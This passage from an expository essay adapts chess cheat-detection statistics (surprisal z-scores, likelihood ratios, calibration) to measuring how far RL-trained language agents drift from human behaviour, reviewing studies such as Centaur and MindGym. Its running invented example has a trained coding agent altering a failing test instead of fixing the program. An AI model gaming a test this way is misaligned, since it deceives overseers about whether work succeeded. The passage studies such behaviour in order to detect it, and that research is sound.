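Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, tried a simple version of this test. They trained one model for each of seven skill groups and assigned every new game to the group whose model gave its moves the highest probability. Using the first 16 half-moves, they assigned 31.7% of games correctly, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Using 100 half-moves, accuracy fell to 26.8% overall, and from 43.3% to 15.3% for the strongest group.

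Including more moves should improve the result if the models' probabilities are accurate. But these models were given only the previous four half-moves, not the board position. That is often enough in an opening that thousands of people have played, but far too little later in the game, so including later moves adds more error than information.

Even with accurate move probabilities, this test always returns a human rating, including for a policy that plays like no human. A policy that mixes brilliant moves with beginners' mistakes might get a rating of 1700, although nobody rated 1700 plays that way. The estimate therefore needs a second test that checks whether the moves fit the rating.

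### Too much surprise and too little

The surprisal of a move is −log p_r(m), so an improbable move has a high surprisal. A player's total can be compared with the total that the model predicts for humans of that rating. In a position where the available moves have probabilities p_i, the expected surprisal H and its variance V are

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

V = Σ p_i (log p_i)² − H²

and over a series of positions

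z = (total surprisal − Σ H_t) / √(Σ V_t)

If people choose among three moves in a position with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the surprisals of those moves are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. The expected surprisal is H = 1.03 and its variance is V = 0.133. Over a hundred positions like this, the total surprisal has an expected value of 103.0 and a standard deviation of 3.6.

| Policy | Total surprisal | z |
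|---|---|---|
| Always the most common move | 69.3 | −9.2 |
| Moves in human proportions | about 103 | about 0 |
| Always the least common move | 160.9 | +15.9 |

The test must be two-sided because a policy that always picks the most common human move has a total surprisal much lower than a person's. If half of all people choose something else in each position, a person would almost never pick the most common move 100 times in a row. A test that flagged only high surprisal would miss this policy.

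Language agents can easily end up with this pattern. Developers can set a model to always output its most probable choice instead of sampling from its probabilities. RL can have a similar effect, because if the most rewarded action is also the most common human one, training makes the model choose it even more often.

Always choosing the most probable move also tends to improve play, because people make many different mistakes but often agree on good moves. Zhang and colleagues had two versions of Allie, both without search, play people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, and with Allie's rating setting at about the same level, the version that sampled its moves performed at 2136 and the version that always played its most probable move performed at 2260. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that Maia-1100, which learned from players rated around 1100, has a rating of about 1600 on human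 platforms, and the same effect may help explain the difference.

A policy can have a normal average surprisal without playing like a human, because high and low surprisals can cancel out. In the three-move position, a policy could play the most common human move 63% of the time, the least common 37% of the time and the middle one never. Its average surprisal would be 1.03, the same as for people. Counting how often it chooses moves from each probability range would reveal the difference.

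Surprisal also doesn't measure whether an unusual move was good. A terrible move can be as rare as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. Cohen, in *Chess*, mentions a study suggesting that it is important to account for a move's quality as well as its probability, but adds that it is unclear what should count as a good move. Leaving out quality is useful in a test for drift, because strange failures matter as much as strange successes.

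### A human alone or a human with an engine

The third test compares two explanations of the same moves. One is a human rated r. The other is a human rated r who plays the engine's move with probability k on each turn and otherwise chooses normally. If p is the human probability of the engine's move, that move has probability (1 − k) × p + k under the second explanation. Every other move has its human probability times 1 − k. Dividing the second explanation's probability by the first's gives the factor by which each move changes the odds of cheating:

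engine's move: (1 − k) + k / p

any other move: 1 − k

With k = 0.3, the factors are:

| Move played | Human probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's move, hard to find | 0.05 | 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.05 = 6.7 |
| Engine's move, obvious | 0.9 | 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.9 = 1.03 |
| Not the engine's move | any | 0.7 |

Obvious moves barely change the result, so the test needs no separate rule for recaptures and other forced moves. Suppose a player makes ten moves, of which two are hard engine moves, five are obvious ones and three are not the engine's choice. The factors multiply to 6.7² × 1.03⁵ × 0.7³, or about 18. If the player had missed one of the hard moves, the result would be about 1.9. Roughly five moves that differ from the engine's cancel one hard engine move.

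The result depends on k, the assumed share of moves on which a cheat uses the engine. Suppose k is 0.3 and the engine's move has a human probability of 0.5 in each of 100 positions. Each match then multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.3, and each miss multiplies them by 0.7. A cheat who uses the engine on 30% of moves will match about 65 times, which multiplies the odds by nearly 100. One who uses it on 5% will match only 52 or 53 times, and the odds will fall to about 0.04 of their starting value. A test designed for heavy cheating can therefore make light cheating look like honest play. Averaging the results over several values of k reduces this problem, but even with k = 0.05, the second cheat's odds would rise by only about 13%.

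Laarhoven and Ponukumati (2022), in *Towards Transparent Cheat Detection in Online Chess*, applied the decision-making preferences of humans and computers to cheat detection. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) suggests using either people in general or the player's own past games as a baseline for suspicious play. For a language agent, comparison with people measures how human its behaviour is, and comparison with its own earlier versions measures how much training has changed it. The second comparison is easier because developers can query the earlier versions as often as they like, but an agent can differ from its earlier versions without behaving less like people.

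An agent has no engine to consult, so the mixture in the second explanation can be replaced with the effect of RL with a KL penalty, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward / β). For the invented coding agent, training with β at 0.2 changed the shares of repairing the program, asking a colleague and altering the test from 70%, 25% and 5% to 65%, 1% and 34%. Seeing the agent alter the test multiplies the odds that it is following the trained policy rather than the original one by 6.8, while seeing it repair the program multiplies them by 0.92. Asking a colleague multiplies them by about 0.05, so a single request for help outweighs one altered test. A detector that only looked for suspicious actions would miss the evidence from requests for help.

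### Why accuracy is not calibration

All three tests use the model's probabilities, whereas human-move accuracy depends only on which move the model ranks first. An accurate model can therefore be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match real frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, people play about 5% of the moves to which it gives a probability of 5%.

Suppose people choose among three moves 57%, 23% and 20% of the time. Model A gives exactly these probabilities, while Model B gives 90%, 5% and 5%. Both models have the same top move, so both have an accuracy of 57%. But over 100 such positions, Model B predicts a total surprisal of 39 with a standard deviation of 8.7, while the actual total for honest players averages 135. A surprisal test based on Model B would therefore give the average honest player a z-score of 11.

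*UniMaia* (2026) reports expected accuracy as well as accuracy. Expected accuracy is the probability the model gave to the move actually played. It uses more information than accuracy but rewards overconfidence. Model B would average 53% and Model A 42%, although Model A is exactly right. Average surprisal, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, at 0.98 for Model A and 1.35 for Model B.

Some of the chess papers report average surprisal or its exponential, perplexity. Tang and colleagues give a perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, so a human move was about as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely ones. The best of the older Maia models scored 4.67. For a small version of Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues report an average surprisal of 1.387 on blitz games, so two hundred ordinary moves from that test would have a total surprisal of about 277. Taking the expected total from real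 games corrects for a model that is overconfident on average, but the games must resemble the ones under investigation in rating, time limit and type of position.

An average can still hide errors in the smallest probabilities, which affect the likelihood ratio most. Suppose a model assigns a hard engine move a probability of 0.05, but people find it 10% of the time. With k = 0.3, the test uses a factor of 6.7 when the correct factor is 3.7. If the model assigns 0.001 and the true probability is 0.01, the test multiplies the odds by 301 instead of 31. For an obvious move, an estimate of 0.90 instead of 0.85 changes the factor only from 1.05 to 1.03.

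These errors also accumulate across positions. With correct probabilities, the factor for an honest player averages 1 (0.05 × 6.7 + 0.95 × 0.7). If people actually find the move 10% of the time rather than 5%, the average rises to 1.3, and the average product over ten such positions is nearly 14. Most honest players' odds of cheating would still fall, but the few who found several of the hard moves would look much guiltier than they should.

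Kumar S writes that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, as all earlier human chess models do, because blunders are rare. This could be a serious calibration error or none at all. If every player has a 10% chance of making a particular blunder, a perfectly calibrated model will never name it as the most likely move. Kumar S also infers that Otter is better calibrated because the human move was more often among its top five choices, but this result depends only on how Otter ranks the moves. Tang and colleagues offer more relevant evidence, finding that Maia-2 gave the moves people actually played higher probabilities than the older Maia did, with the largest improvement for blunders and other errors.

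Zhang and colleagues use "calibration" in another sense, calling a program skill-calibrated if it wins about half its games against opponents of any rating. In a test of several thousand games, played by four versions of Allie and by Maia, Allie with search came within 49 rating points of this on average. This result measures playing strength, and two equally strong players can choose very different moves.

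To check calibration, a tester can collect all the moves to which the model gave a probability of about 5% and check whether people played about 5% of them. This takes a lot of data for rare moves. If people play a kind of move once in 1,000 times, 100,000 cases will contain only about 100 examples, and chance could easily change that number by 20. Lichess has enough games at most ratings, but few at the top. The 884,049 positions in the blitz test included only 205 with ratings above 2850, so Monroe and colleagues had to add newer games to measure accuracy there.

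The models are also worst at capturing the reasons behind strong players' moves. Monroe and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty inherent in people's choices and uncertainty that a better model could remove. They argue that the uncertainty about weak players' moves is mostly of the first kind, and about strong players' moves mostly of the second. An expert's move may therefore have a high surprisal only because the model doesn't capture the reason for it. This is a disadvantage for testing agents, which are often most interesting where they perform at or above expert level.

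Engine help can also lead to positions that human games rarely reach, where the model has had little training data. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) examined this by pairing Maia with Leela, a strong engine, and choosing randomly between their suggestions during games against Stockfish. Maia's suggestions still showed most of the human biases the study looked for. One exception was people's reluctance to move pieces backwards, as Maia did not avoid such moves more than Leela did. Maia therefore kept at least some of its humanlike style in unfamiliar positions, but a likelihood ratio would also require Maia's probabilities to remain accurate there.

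## Building a human reference for a language agent

An agent that repairs software or orders office supplies has no list of legal moves, no engine to evaluate them, no rating and few comparable human records. To calculate a z-score for it, researchers first have to decide what counts as one move, which actions count as the same move, and whose choices to compare the agent's with.

### Cutting work into decision points

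Computers record work as clicks, key presses and commands, which don't correspond well to chess moves. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 work tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a logo, to 48 people and four AI agents. Recordings of people averaged 5,831 raw actions, or 981 after consecutive key presses and scrolls were merged. The agents averaged 34, partly because a person types a short phrase at a time while an agent can enter a whole file in one action.

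The researchers therefore grouped the actions into steps, each with a recognisable sub-goal. Their software looked for large changes between screenshots, such as a switch from a browser to a code editor, and a language model then merged neighbouring segments that served the same purpose. At this level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, compared with 84.0% among people working without AI. The agents wrote code for almost everything, including slides and logos. One level down, their steps matched those of people who wrote programs for the task 34.9% of the time, and those of people who didn't 7.1% of the time.

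These agents therefore worked more like people when their actions were compared in larger steps. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern by measuring how often short sequences of actions recurred in different recordings. For raw clicks and key presses, sighted people scored 86.2 out of 100 for similarity to each other, and an agent scored 42.8 for similarity to them. For methods, such as "open" or "edit", the scores were 76.8 and 73.5.

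The researchers also tried to identify which of 18 people and agents had produced a recording. Their classifier recognised the agents 83.3% of the time from descriptions of what each action did in the interface, but only 20.0% of the time from methods, which are coarser steps. Coarse steps leave out a lot of information, but some of it is of little interest here. For example, the agent double-clicked about twice as often as sighted people did. This helps distinguish it from a person, but we already know it isn't one, and the double-clicks don't show whether training has changed its more important choices.

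Some important choices are visible only across several steps. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun et al., 2026) studied competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website, and treated each deliberately saved version of the code as one step. Measured by broad categories of edits, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was about as close to the top human competitors as groups of humans were to each other. But people changed direction in 25% of their edits, for example by switching to another type of model, while Codex did so in 9% and a second agent, MLEvolve, in 58%. The top competitors returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where this was possible. Codex did this once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did.

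A tester could try several step sizes and report the one that makes an agent look strangest. Fixing the size in advance prevents this, as Regan does with the range of turns in his screening. Treating each sub-goal as one decision is a reasonable default for long tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a set of computer tasks, an agent averaged 55.1 steps per run, tasks averaged 9.2 sub-goals, and 98.3% of the steps served only one sub-goal. Counting sub-goals gives much less data, about nine decisions per run instead of 55, but the 55 steps are far from independent.

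The boundaries between steps will remain partly a matter of judgement. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected 136 errors in their automatic method labels and found that 93.4% concerned where one method stopped and the next began. For example, if a person opens the "Save As" window and then changes the file's format, opening the window could belong to either method.

### When two actions are the same move

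Clicking "Save" and pressing Ctrl+S have the same effect, and a request for help can have thousands of wordings. The probability that matters is the total for all the outputs that amount to the same action:

P(action) = Σ P(output), over all outputs that carry out the action

In the invented case of the failing test, people ask a colleague 25% of the time. Suppose they use three wordings, with probabilities of 10%, 9% and 6%. Asking has a surprisal of only 1.4, but each wording has a surprisal of at least 2.3. A test that scored the exact words would make an ordinary request look suspicious, and longer messages would usually look more suspicious.

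Researchers who predict people's behaviour online have used both strict and lenient rules to judge whether a predicted action is correct. *Customer-R1* (2025), which simulates online shoppers, counts a predicted search as correct only if the action type, search box and exact text all match. *HATS* (2026), a method for producing training data for agents, also accepts an equivalent action or one that achieves the same sub-goal. *UXSim* (2026) compares search queries by meaning, but checks clicks against the results people actually chose.

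A fixed list of labels makes the counting easier. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had a language model label each stretch of a recording with one of 14 methods, so that a menu command and a keyboard shortcut could receive the same label. The model's labels agreed with a human annotator's on 83% of sighted people's actions and 93% of an agent's. This difference in labelling errors could be mistaken for a difference in behaviour.

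Labels can also be too broad. Repairing the program and altering the test are both edits, so a tester who used the label "edit" would merge the two actions that most need separating. In the example, people repair the program 70% of the time, ask 25% of the time and alter the test 5% of the time, while the trained agent's rates are 65%, 1% and 34%. The KL divergence of the agent from people is 0.57. Merging the two kinds of edit reduces it to 0.24, all of which comes from the agent's failure to ask. Merging actions can never increase the KL divergence, so if the labels are accurate, broad ones can cause a test to miss drift but not to detect drift that isn't there.

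### Values without an engine, skill without a rating

An agent's actions can be scored the way a chess engine scores moves only where someone can check which action was best. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapted 25 psychology tasks for language agents, and only 17 of them have a defined best action. One of those 17 is the N-back task, in which the player sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the ultimatum game, another player offers a split of 100 points, and rejecting the offer leaves both with nothing. A player who rejects an offer of 10 points loses those points, but that is a reasonable choice for someone who would rather punish an unfair offer. Even for choices between lotteries, the researchers had to define the best option as the one with the higher average payoff, although many people reasonably prefer a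 safer one.

Real work often has a final score and sometimes has intermediate ones. Kaggle, for example, scores every submitted version, but not the edits that the competitor considered and rejected. A tester could estimate the value of those edits by having an agent continue many times from each alternative and averaging the results. This would take a lot of compute, and the estimates would depend on how that agent continues, much as Stockfish's evaluation of a move depends on Stockfish.

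Most work tasks have no equivalent of a chess engine, which centipawn loss and Regan's choice model both require. The surprisal test can still be used because it needs only the probabilities of human choices.

Skill is harder to replace because agents' abilities are uneven. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied worked 88% faster than people but succeeded much less often. They wrote code well, but one could not read scanned bills, a trivial task for the human workers, and made up plausible numbers instead. Performance also depends on the software around the model. In the N-back task, GPT-5.6 Luna had a balanced accuracy of 49.7%, no better than chance, when given only the current letter. With a record of the earlier letters, it reached 77.5%. An Elo rating for GPT-5.6 Luna would have to average over tasks and memory systems, so it would not describe the model's behaviour in any of them.

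In *TraceML*, the nearest equivalent of a chess rating is a competitor's Kaggle tier, from Contributor to Grandmaster, or their place on a competition's leaderboard. A tester could use the leaderboard to compare an agent with people who scored similarly in the same competition. Chess models such as Maia-3 take one rating as input, but a reference for agents would need a separate ability level for each kind of task. If the agent beats everyone, the best available comparison is with the strongest people, and some of the measured difference from human behavior will be due to skill.

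### A base model or Centaur as the reference

The most convenient human reference is the agent's own base model. It learned from human writing, it can assign a probability to any text, and the developers already have it. But people write about their work far more often than they record every choice, so a model trained on their writing may predict their decisions poorly.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues measured how well a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, predicts people's choices. They converted 160 psychology experiments into text, in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. The model's average surprisal was 0.58 per choice, so it typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 56%. Cognitive models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments did only slightly better, with an average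 surprisal of 0.56.

The researchers then trained Llama further on the choices of 90% of the participants, and called the result Centaur. On the remaining participants, its average surprisal was 0.44 per choice, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. This is 0.14 lower than Llama's, a difference that adds up to 14 over 100 choices and makes the whole series more than a million times as probable under Centaur as under Llama. A base model is therefore a weaker reference than Centaur for measuring how far an agent is from people.

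Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments it had not learned from. When a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, Centaur's surprisal was 0.51, lower than Llama's 0.63. When a choice between two options gained a third, Centaur's was 0.42 and Llama's was 0.62. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur's was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92, although Centaur typically gave people's answers a probability of only 19%.

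A reference for detecting drift must also assign low probability to non-human behaviour. Binz and colleagues checked this with data from a study of four economic games, in which participants predicted the choices of either a person or an artificial player. Centaur predicted the people correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player only 35% of the time. This is encouraging, but it is a single check in simple games. Centaur would also produce a probability for altering a failing test, but these experiments don't show whether that probability would be right. The participants also came disproportionately from rich Western countries.

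### Records of people doing real work

The obvious remedy is to collect data on people doing the same kind of task as the agent. Online shopping has some of the best records. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions and had language models predict each shopper's next action from the current page and all the shopper's earlier actions. They repeated the experiment on *OPeRA* (2025), a smaller dataset in which 51 shoppers also provided personal profiles and some explanations of their choices. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) later tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on part of OPeRA, giving it a profile of each shopper that a model had inferred.

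In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded everything that 20 people did on their phones for a month. Their model, LongNAP, searches its notes on a person's past behaviour before predicting what that person will do next.

| People observed | Predictor | What counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,526 Amazon users | DeepSeek-R1 | Exact match | 11.86% |
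| 3,526 Amazon users | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on such sessions | Exact match | 17.26% |
| OPeRA shoppers | GPT-4.1 | Exact match | 21.28% |
| OPeRA shoppers (15 people) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Exact match | 25.69% |
| OPeRA shoppers | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on such sessions | Exact match | 35.14% |
| 20 phone users | LongNAP | Score of at least 0.5 from an AI judge | 17.1% |

These figures are far below Maia-3's 57.1% for chess moves, but the tasks are less constrained. For an exact match, a model must predict the same search text as the shopper or pick the same product from a whole page. The models also read a simplified text version of each page, while the shoppers saw photographs. As with the chess models, accuracy doesn't measure whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

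According to Lu and colleagues, people searched 2.82 times per session, over seven times as often as they applied a filter, and only 14% of sessions ended in a purchase. Models without special training used filters too much, rarely revised a search and bought far too often. In one session, a shopper searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, whereas Claude clicked on a product. The researchers suspect that models behave this way because developers train and test agents on completing purchases. Their fine-tuned model did correct the spelling, so a model can learn such habits from records of what people do.

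Most large records lack the information needed to reconstruct the options people had. *SimTrace* (2026) points out that datasets with millions of shopping sessions usually list the items people clicked but not what else was on the screen. People's habits also differ a lot. *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) found that even short browsing sessions can identify the person, so a real person may look unusual compared with a reference that represents the average user.

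Recent records are also a problem because people now use AI at work. In Wang and colleagues' study, 24.5% of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who handed whole tasks to AI shared only 40.3% of their steps with people who worked independently. A reference built from such records would include some of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Regan faces a similar problem with opening moves that players prepared with an engine, and he removes them. Work records rarely have such a clear boundary, so it may be safer to use older ones or to record people who agree to work without AI.

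A single recording of an agent may look quite human. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared people and an agent on 84 tasks in text-based programs. It found that the agent's path resembled a person's about as much as two people's paths resembled each other, but that the agent's own runs were more alike than that. This excess regularity shows up only when the agent repeats the same task several times, and it caused most of the problems in the next experiment.

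### MindGym: one small network per task

Cao and colleagues trained a separate small neural network for each of the 25 tasks in their collection, MindGym, rather than one model of all human behaviour. Each network learned from the choices of people who had done that task, more than 500 of them in nearly every case. Some of the data came from Psych-201, the collection used in the 2026 study that found post-training makes models less human-like. The tasks cover memory, learning, risk, planning and dealings with other people. In 23 of them, the player chooses from a fixed list of actions, which removes the problem of wording. For participants not in the training data, the networks predicted these choices an average of 37.6 percentage points more accurately than random guessing.

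The networks make it possible to score behaviour that no participant produced. In Centaur's main test, the model predicts one choice at a time, always continuing from the participant's actual choices. An agent acting alone continues from its own choices, including its odd ones. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods in four tasks by forcing agents to follow a human-like series of choices and then letting them play freely. When forced, the agents would have chosen differently 43% to 53% of the time. In four of eight comparisons, the memory set-up that looked most human differed between the two methods.

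The main experiment used three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, and gave each of them five kinds of memory:

- **Stateless:** only the instructions and the current situation
- **Cumulative:** a full record of the task so far
- **Window:** the last six records
- **Retrieval:** the six records most similar to the current situation
- **Surprise:** summaries of earlier events, with a new event starting whenever something unexpected happened

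Each agent's likelihood score is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the network gave to its T choices:

S = (1/T) × Σ log p(choice_t | everything before it)

This score is the average surprisal with the sign reversed, so a score nearer to zero means more probable choices. To compare tasks, the researchers rescaled it so that random choices get 0 and the average person gets 1. For DeepSeek and Qwen, they could also get the agent's probability for each permitted action, which let them estimate the KL divergence of the agent's choices from the network's. OpenAI's interface did not return these probabilities for GPT.

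| Memory | GPT score | DeepSeek score | Qwen score | DeepSeek KL | Qwen KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0.833 | 0.623 | 0.536 | 0.200 | 0.166 |
| Cumulative | 1.005 | 0.944 | 0.835 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Window | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.775 | 0.192 | 0.148 |
| Retrieval | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.750 | 0.241 | 0.186 |
| Surprise | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.806 | 0.186 | 0.139 |

By the score, every kind of memory made both models more human, and GPT with a full record was indistinguishable from the average person. The KL divergence gives much weaker evidence. It fell by about a quarter for DeepSeek with a full record but rose for both models with Retrieval, and no change from Stateless was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

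The two measures disagree because the score also rewards predictability. On average,

S = −(entropy of the agent's choices) − (KL divergence from people)

where entropy is the agent's average surprisal at its own choices, and is zero for an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation. In the example of the failing test, people's choices have an average surprisal of 0.75. An agent that always repaired the program would have one of only 0.36 and so look more human than humans, although its KL divergence would be 0.36 and not zero. In MindGym, lower entropy accounted for 76% to 95% of the improvement in the score under Cumulative, Window and Surprise. Cao and colleagues accordingly describe the agents with memory as more predictable rather than more human-like.

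The score can be badly misleading on the N-back task. Most letters don't match, so a player who always answers "non-match" gives the most common answer every time. This player ignores the task but scores −0.249, higher than real people at −0.458. GPT without memory came close to doing this, answering "non-match" 96.3% of the time. Giving it the full record made it much better at the task but lowered its score from −0.365 to −0.472. The KL divergence is more reliable, at 0.249 for the player who always answers "non-match" and 0.042 for DeepSeek with a full record.

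In 17 of the 20 tasks for which the researchers could estimate the KL divergence, repeating the best-scoring action scored at least as well as people did. The surprisal test in chess is two-sided for the same reason.

Castle two-step, a planning task, is another example. The player chooses one of three doors and then one of three more, and the second door determines the reward. GPT with a full record had a rescaled score of 1.249, well above the average person's, but it repeated its previous first door on 95.8% of transitions between rounds. The human-trained network, playing by itself, repeated its previous first door 49.5% of the time on average, and nearly always between 39% and 63%. As with the policy that always plays the most common chess move, each choice can be probable even though people almost never produce the whole series.

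The remedy is to compare whole runs as well as single choices. Cao and colleagues compared runs on 44 features, such as how often the player switches after a loss. The share of the agents' feature values that fell within the human-trained networks' normal range was 53% without memory and only 34% with a full record. The set-up with the highest likelihood scores was the least human of the five by this measure.

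The networks may also be wrong in situations that people rarely reach. In one task, a player earns a point for each pump of a balloon but loses them all if it bursts. People pumped about 37 times per balloon, while the agents pumped between 1.5 and 5.3 times. After 20 balloons, few participants can have had a history like an agent's, so the network has to extrapolate from people who behaved quite differently. Cao and colleagues suggest asking people to continue from the agents' histories. In chess, this would mean setting up the strange position and finding out what human players would do in it. A tester could not do this for every decision, but could do it for the few that contribute most to a suspicious result.

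### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on whose actions the average covers:

KL(people ‖ agent) = Σ (people's probability) × log(people's probability / agent's probability)

KL(agent ‖ people) = Σ (agent's probability) × log(agent's probability / people's probability)

KL(people ‖ agent) measures how well a model predicts what people do. Binz and colleagues evaluated Centaur in this direction, and the studies of shoppers and phone users did something similar, starting with human choices and checking how well a model predicted them. KL(agent ‖ people) measures how plausible the agent's actions would be for a person. The chess tests use this direction, because an investigator starts with the suspect's moves and calculates how probable they were for a human.

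For the agent with the failing test, KL(people ‖ agent) is large, at 0.76, because people often ask for help and the agent almost never does. KL(agent ‖ people) is also large, at 0.57, because the agent often alters the test, which people rarely do.

A chess-style test therefore detects an agent's strange actions well but is poor at detecting ordinary actions that the agent has stopped taking. If people ask for help 5% of the time and an agent never does, but otherwise chooses in human proportions, KL(agent ‖ people) is only 0.05, while KL(people ‖ agent) is infinite because the agent never takes an action that people sometimes take. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that agents usually reached the same main goal as people but often left out secondary ones, such as looking for help or closing unneeded windows.

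Developers can compare the agent with people in both directions. They can run the agent on records of human work and see what probabilities it gives to people's choices, which requires no model of people. They can also let the agent work freely and score its choices with a human reference. Both measurements are harder for agents that reason at length before acting, because an action's probability is then an average over all the lines of reasoning that might lead to it, and each run shows only one. An outside tester who sees only the agent's actions can calculate their surprisal but can't directly separate drift from predictability. To do that, the tester would have to restart the agent many times from the same situation and count how often it chose each action.

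## How far post-training moves language models from human behaviour

The most direct way to measure drift from human behaviour would be to give an agent the same work before and after RL and score every decision with a calibrated model of people doing that work. None of the studies below runs this full chess-style procedure. MindGym came close, but it compared kinds of memory rather than stages of training. Some studies compare models with people but mix RL with other training, while others isolate RL but compare the result only with the model it started from.

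### Predicting people in psychology experiments

The largest comparison with people uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, containing 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, the person sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for real words and another for invented ones. Binz and colleagues had each model read the transcript up to a response and recorded the surprisal it assigned to the key the person pressed. As in the tests of Centaur, this measures how well a model predicts people, not how human its own choices are.

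The study compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models. For each experiment, it reported Cohen's d, the difference between the two versions' average surprisal divided by the spread of the scores. Post-trained models predicted human behaviour less well in almost every comparison. The average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for adding vision.

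These effects are consistent but small. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.14 means a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model is worse than a randomly chosen score from its base model about 54% of the time.

However, the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so newer assistants may not predict people any worse than older ones did, even though more of what the base model had learned is lost in post-training.

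The gap appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

Greater certainty cannot fully explain why post-trained models do worse on surprisal. Certainty alone would not lower their accuracy, which depends only on the choice a model ranks first. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in the experiments with a fixed list of options, so post-training must have changed which choice the models ranked first at least some of the time. This result doesn't show how much of the gap in surprisal comes from greater certainty.

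Telling the models details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, changed predictions by only −0.02 to 0.02 on the same scale, so prompting an agent to act like a particular person probably wouldn't undo the drift. Training on human choices does help. Centaur, which was trained on an earlier and smaller collection of experiments, improved by 0.28 on tasks it had not seen. Post-training moves a model towards whatever its developers train it on, which is rarely a record of how people actually behave.

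### Textbook answers and repeated games

People's choices are harder to predict when they depend on what another player has done. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one of these, a persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer gradually learns whether to trust the descriptions. The researchers took the probability each model assigned to answers such as "accept" and "reject" and correlated it with what people did. In each comparison, the model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor.

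| Human decisions | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Two-player matrix games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Two-player matrix games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the multi-round games, base models won 213 comparisons to 22, or nearly 10 to 1. They still won by about 5 to 1 when both models received the same prompt, whether in plain text or in the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned. The 235 comparisons are not fully independent, since 97 involve Qwen models, but base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

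The result reversed in one-round games and lotteries, and also within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, before either player had a history to respond to, post-trained models won 61 to 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

This pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' argument that post-training teaches models the behaviour people endorse rather than how people actually behave, because the two differ more once players have something to retaliate for.

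The researchers tested part of this account on the one-round games by calculating each game's Nash equilibrium, the combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. On average, post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 and base models' at 0.28, so post-training had moved the predictions towards the theoretical solution. The reversal also makes general damage to the models an unlikely explanation, since damaged models should have done worse than base models on every kind of game. But one-round games are standard textbook examples, so post-trained models may do well on them partly because they are better at recalling the standard analysis.

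The lottery result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made models worse at predicting people in every domain, including risky choices. However, both the tasks and the measures differ. Suppose people choose the safer option in three lotteries 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and a model predicts 5%, 50% and 95%. The predictions correlate perfectly with people's choice rates, but they greatly exaggerate people's preferences and would have a poor average surprisal. A chess-style test uses the probabilities themselves, so it would count the exaggeration as a departure from human behaviour.

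### What Go and Diplomacy showed first

Neither of these studies separates RL from the other kinds of post-training. Silver and colleagues separated RL from imitation when they compared Go networks, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play, while a language agent starts from imitation.

The board game Diplomacy is a closer precedent. Its seven players form and break alliances, so a player whose behaviour makes no sense to the others does badly, even if the moves are clever. An agent trained only against copies of itself can settle on conventions that human players don't share. In 2022, researchers at Meta addressed this by penalising their agent, Diplodocus, for moving away from a model of human play, much as language-model developers penalise moving away from an earlier policy. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of the agent came first and third in an Elo ranking. RL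 can therefore produce strong play without going far from human behaviour, if the developers have a good model of people and penalise departures from it strongly enough.

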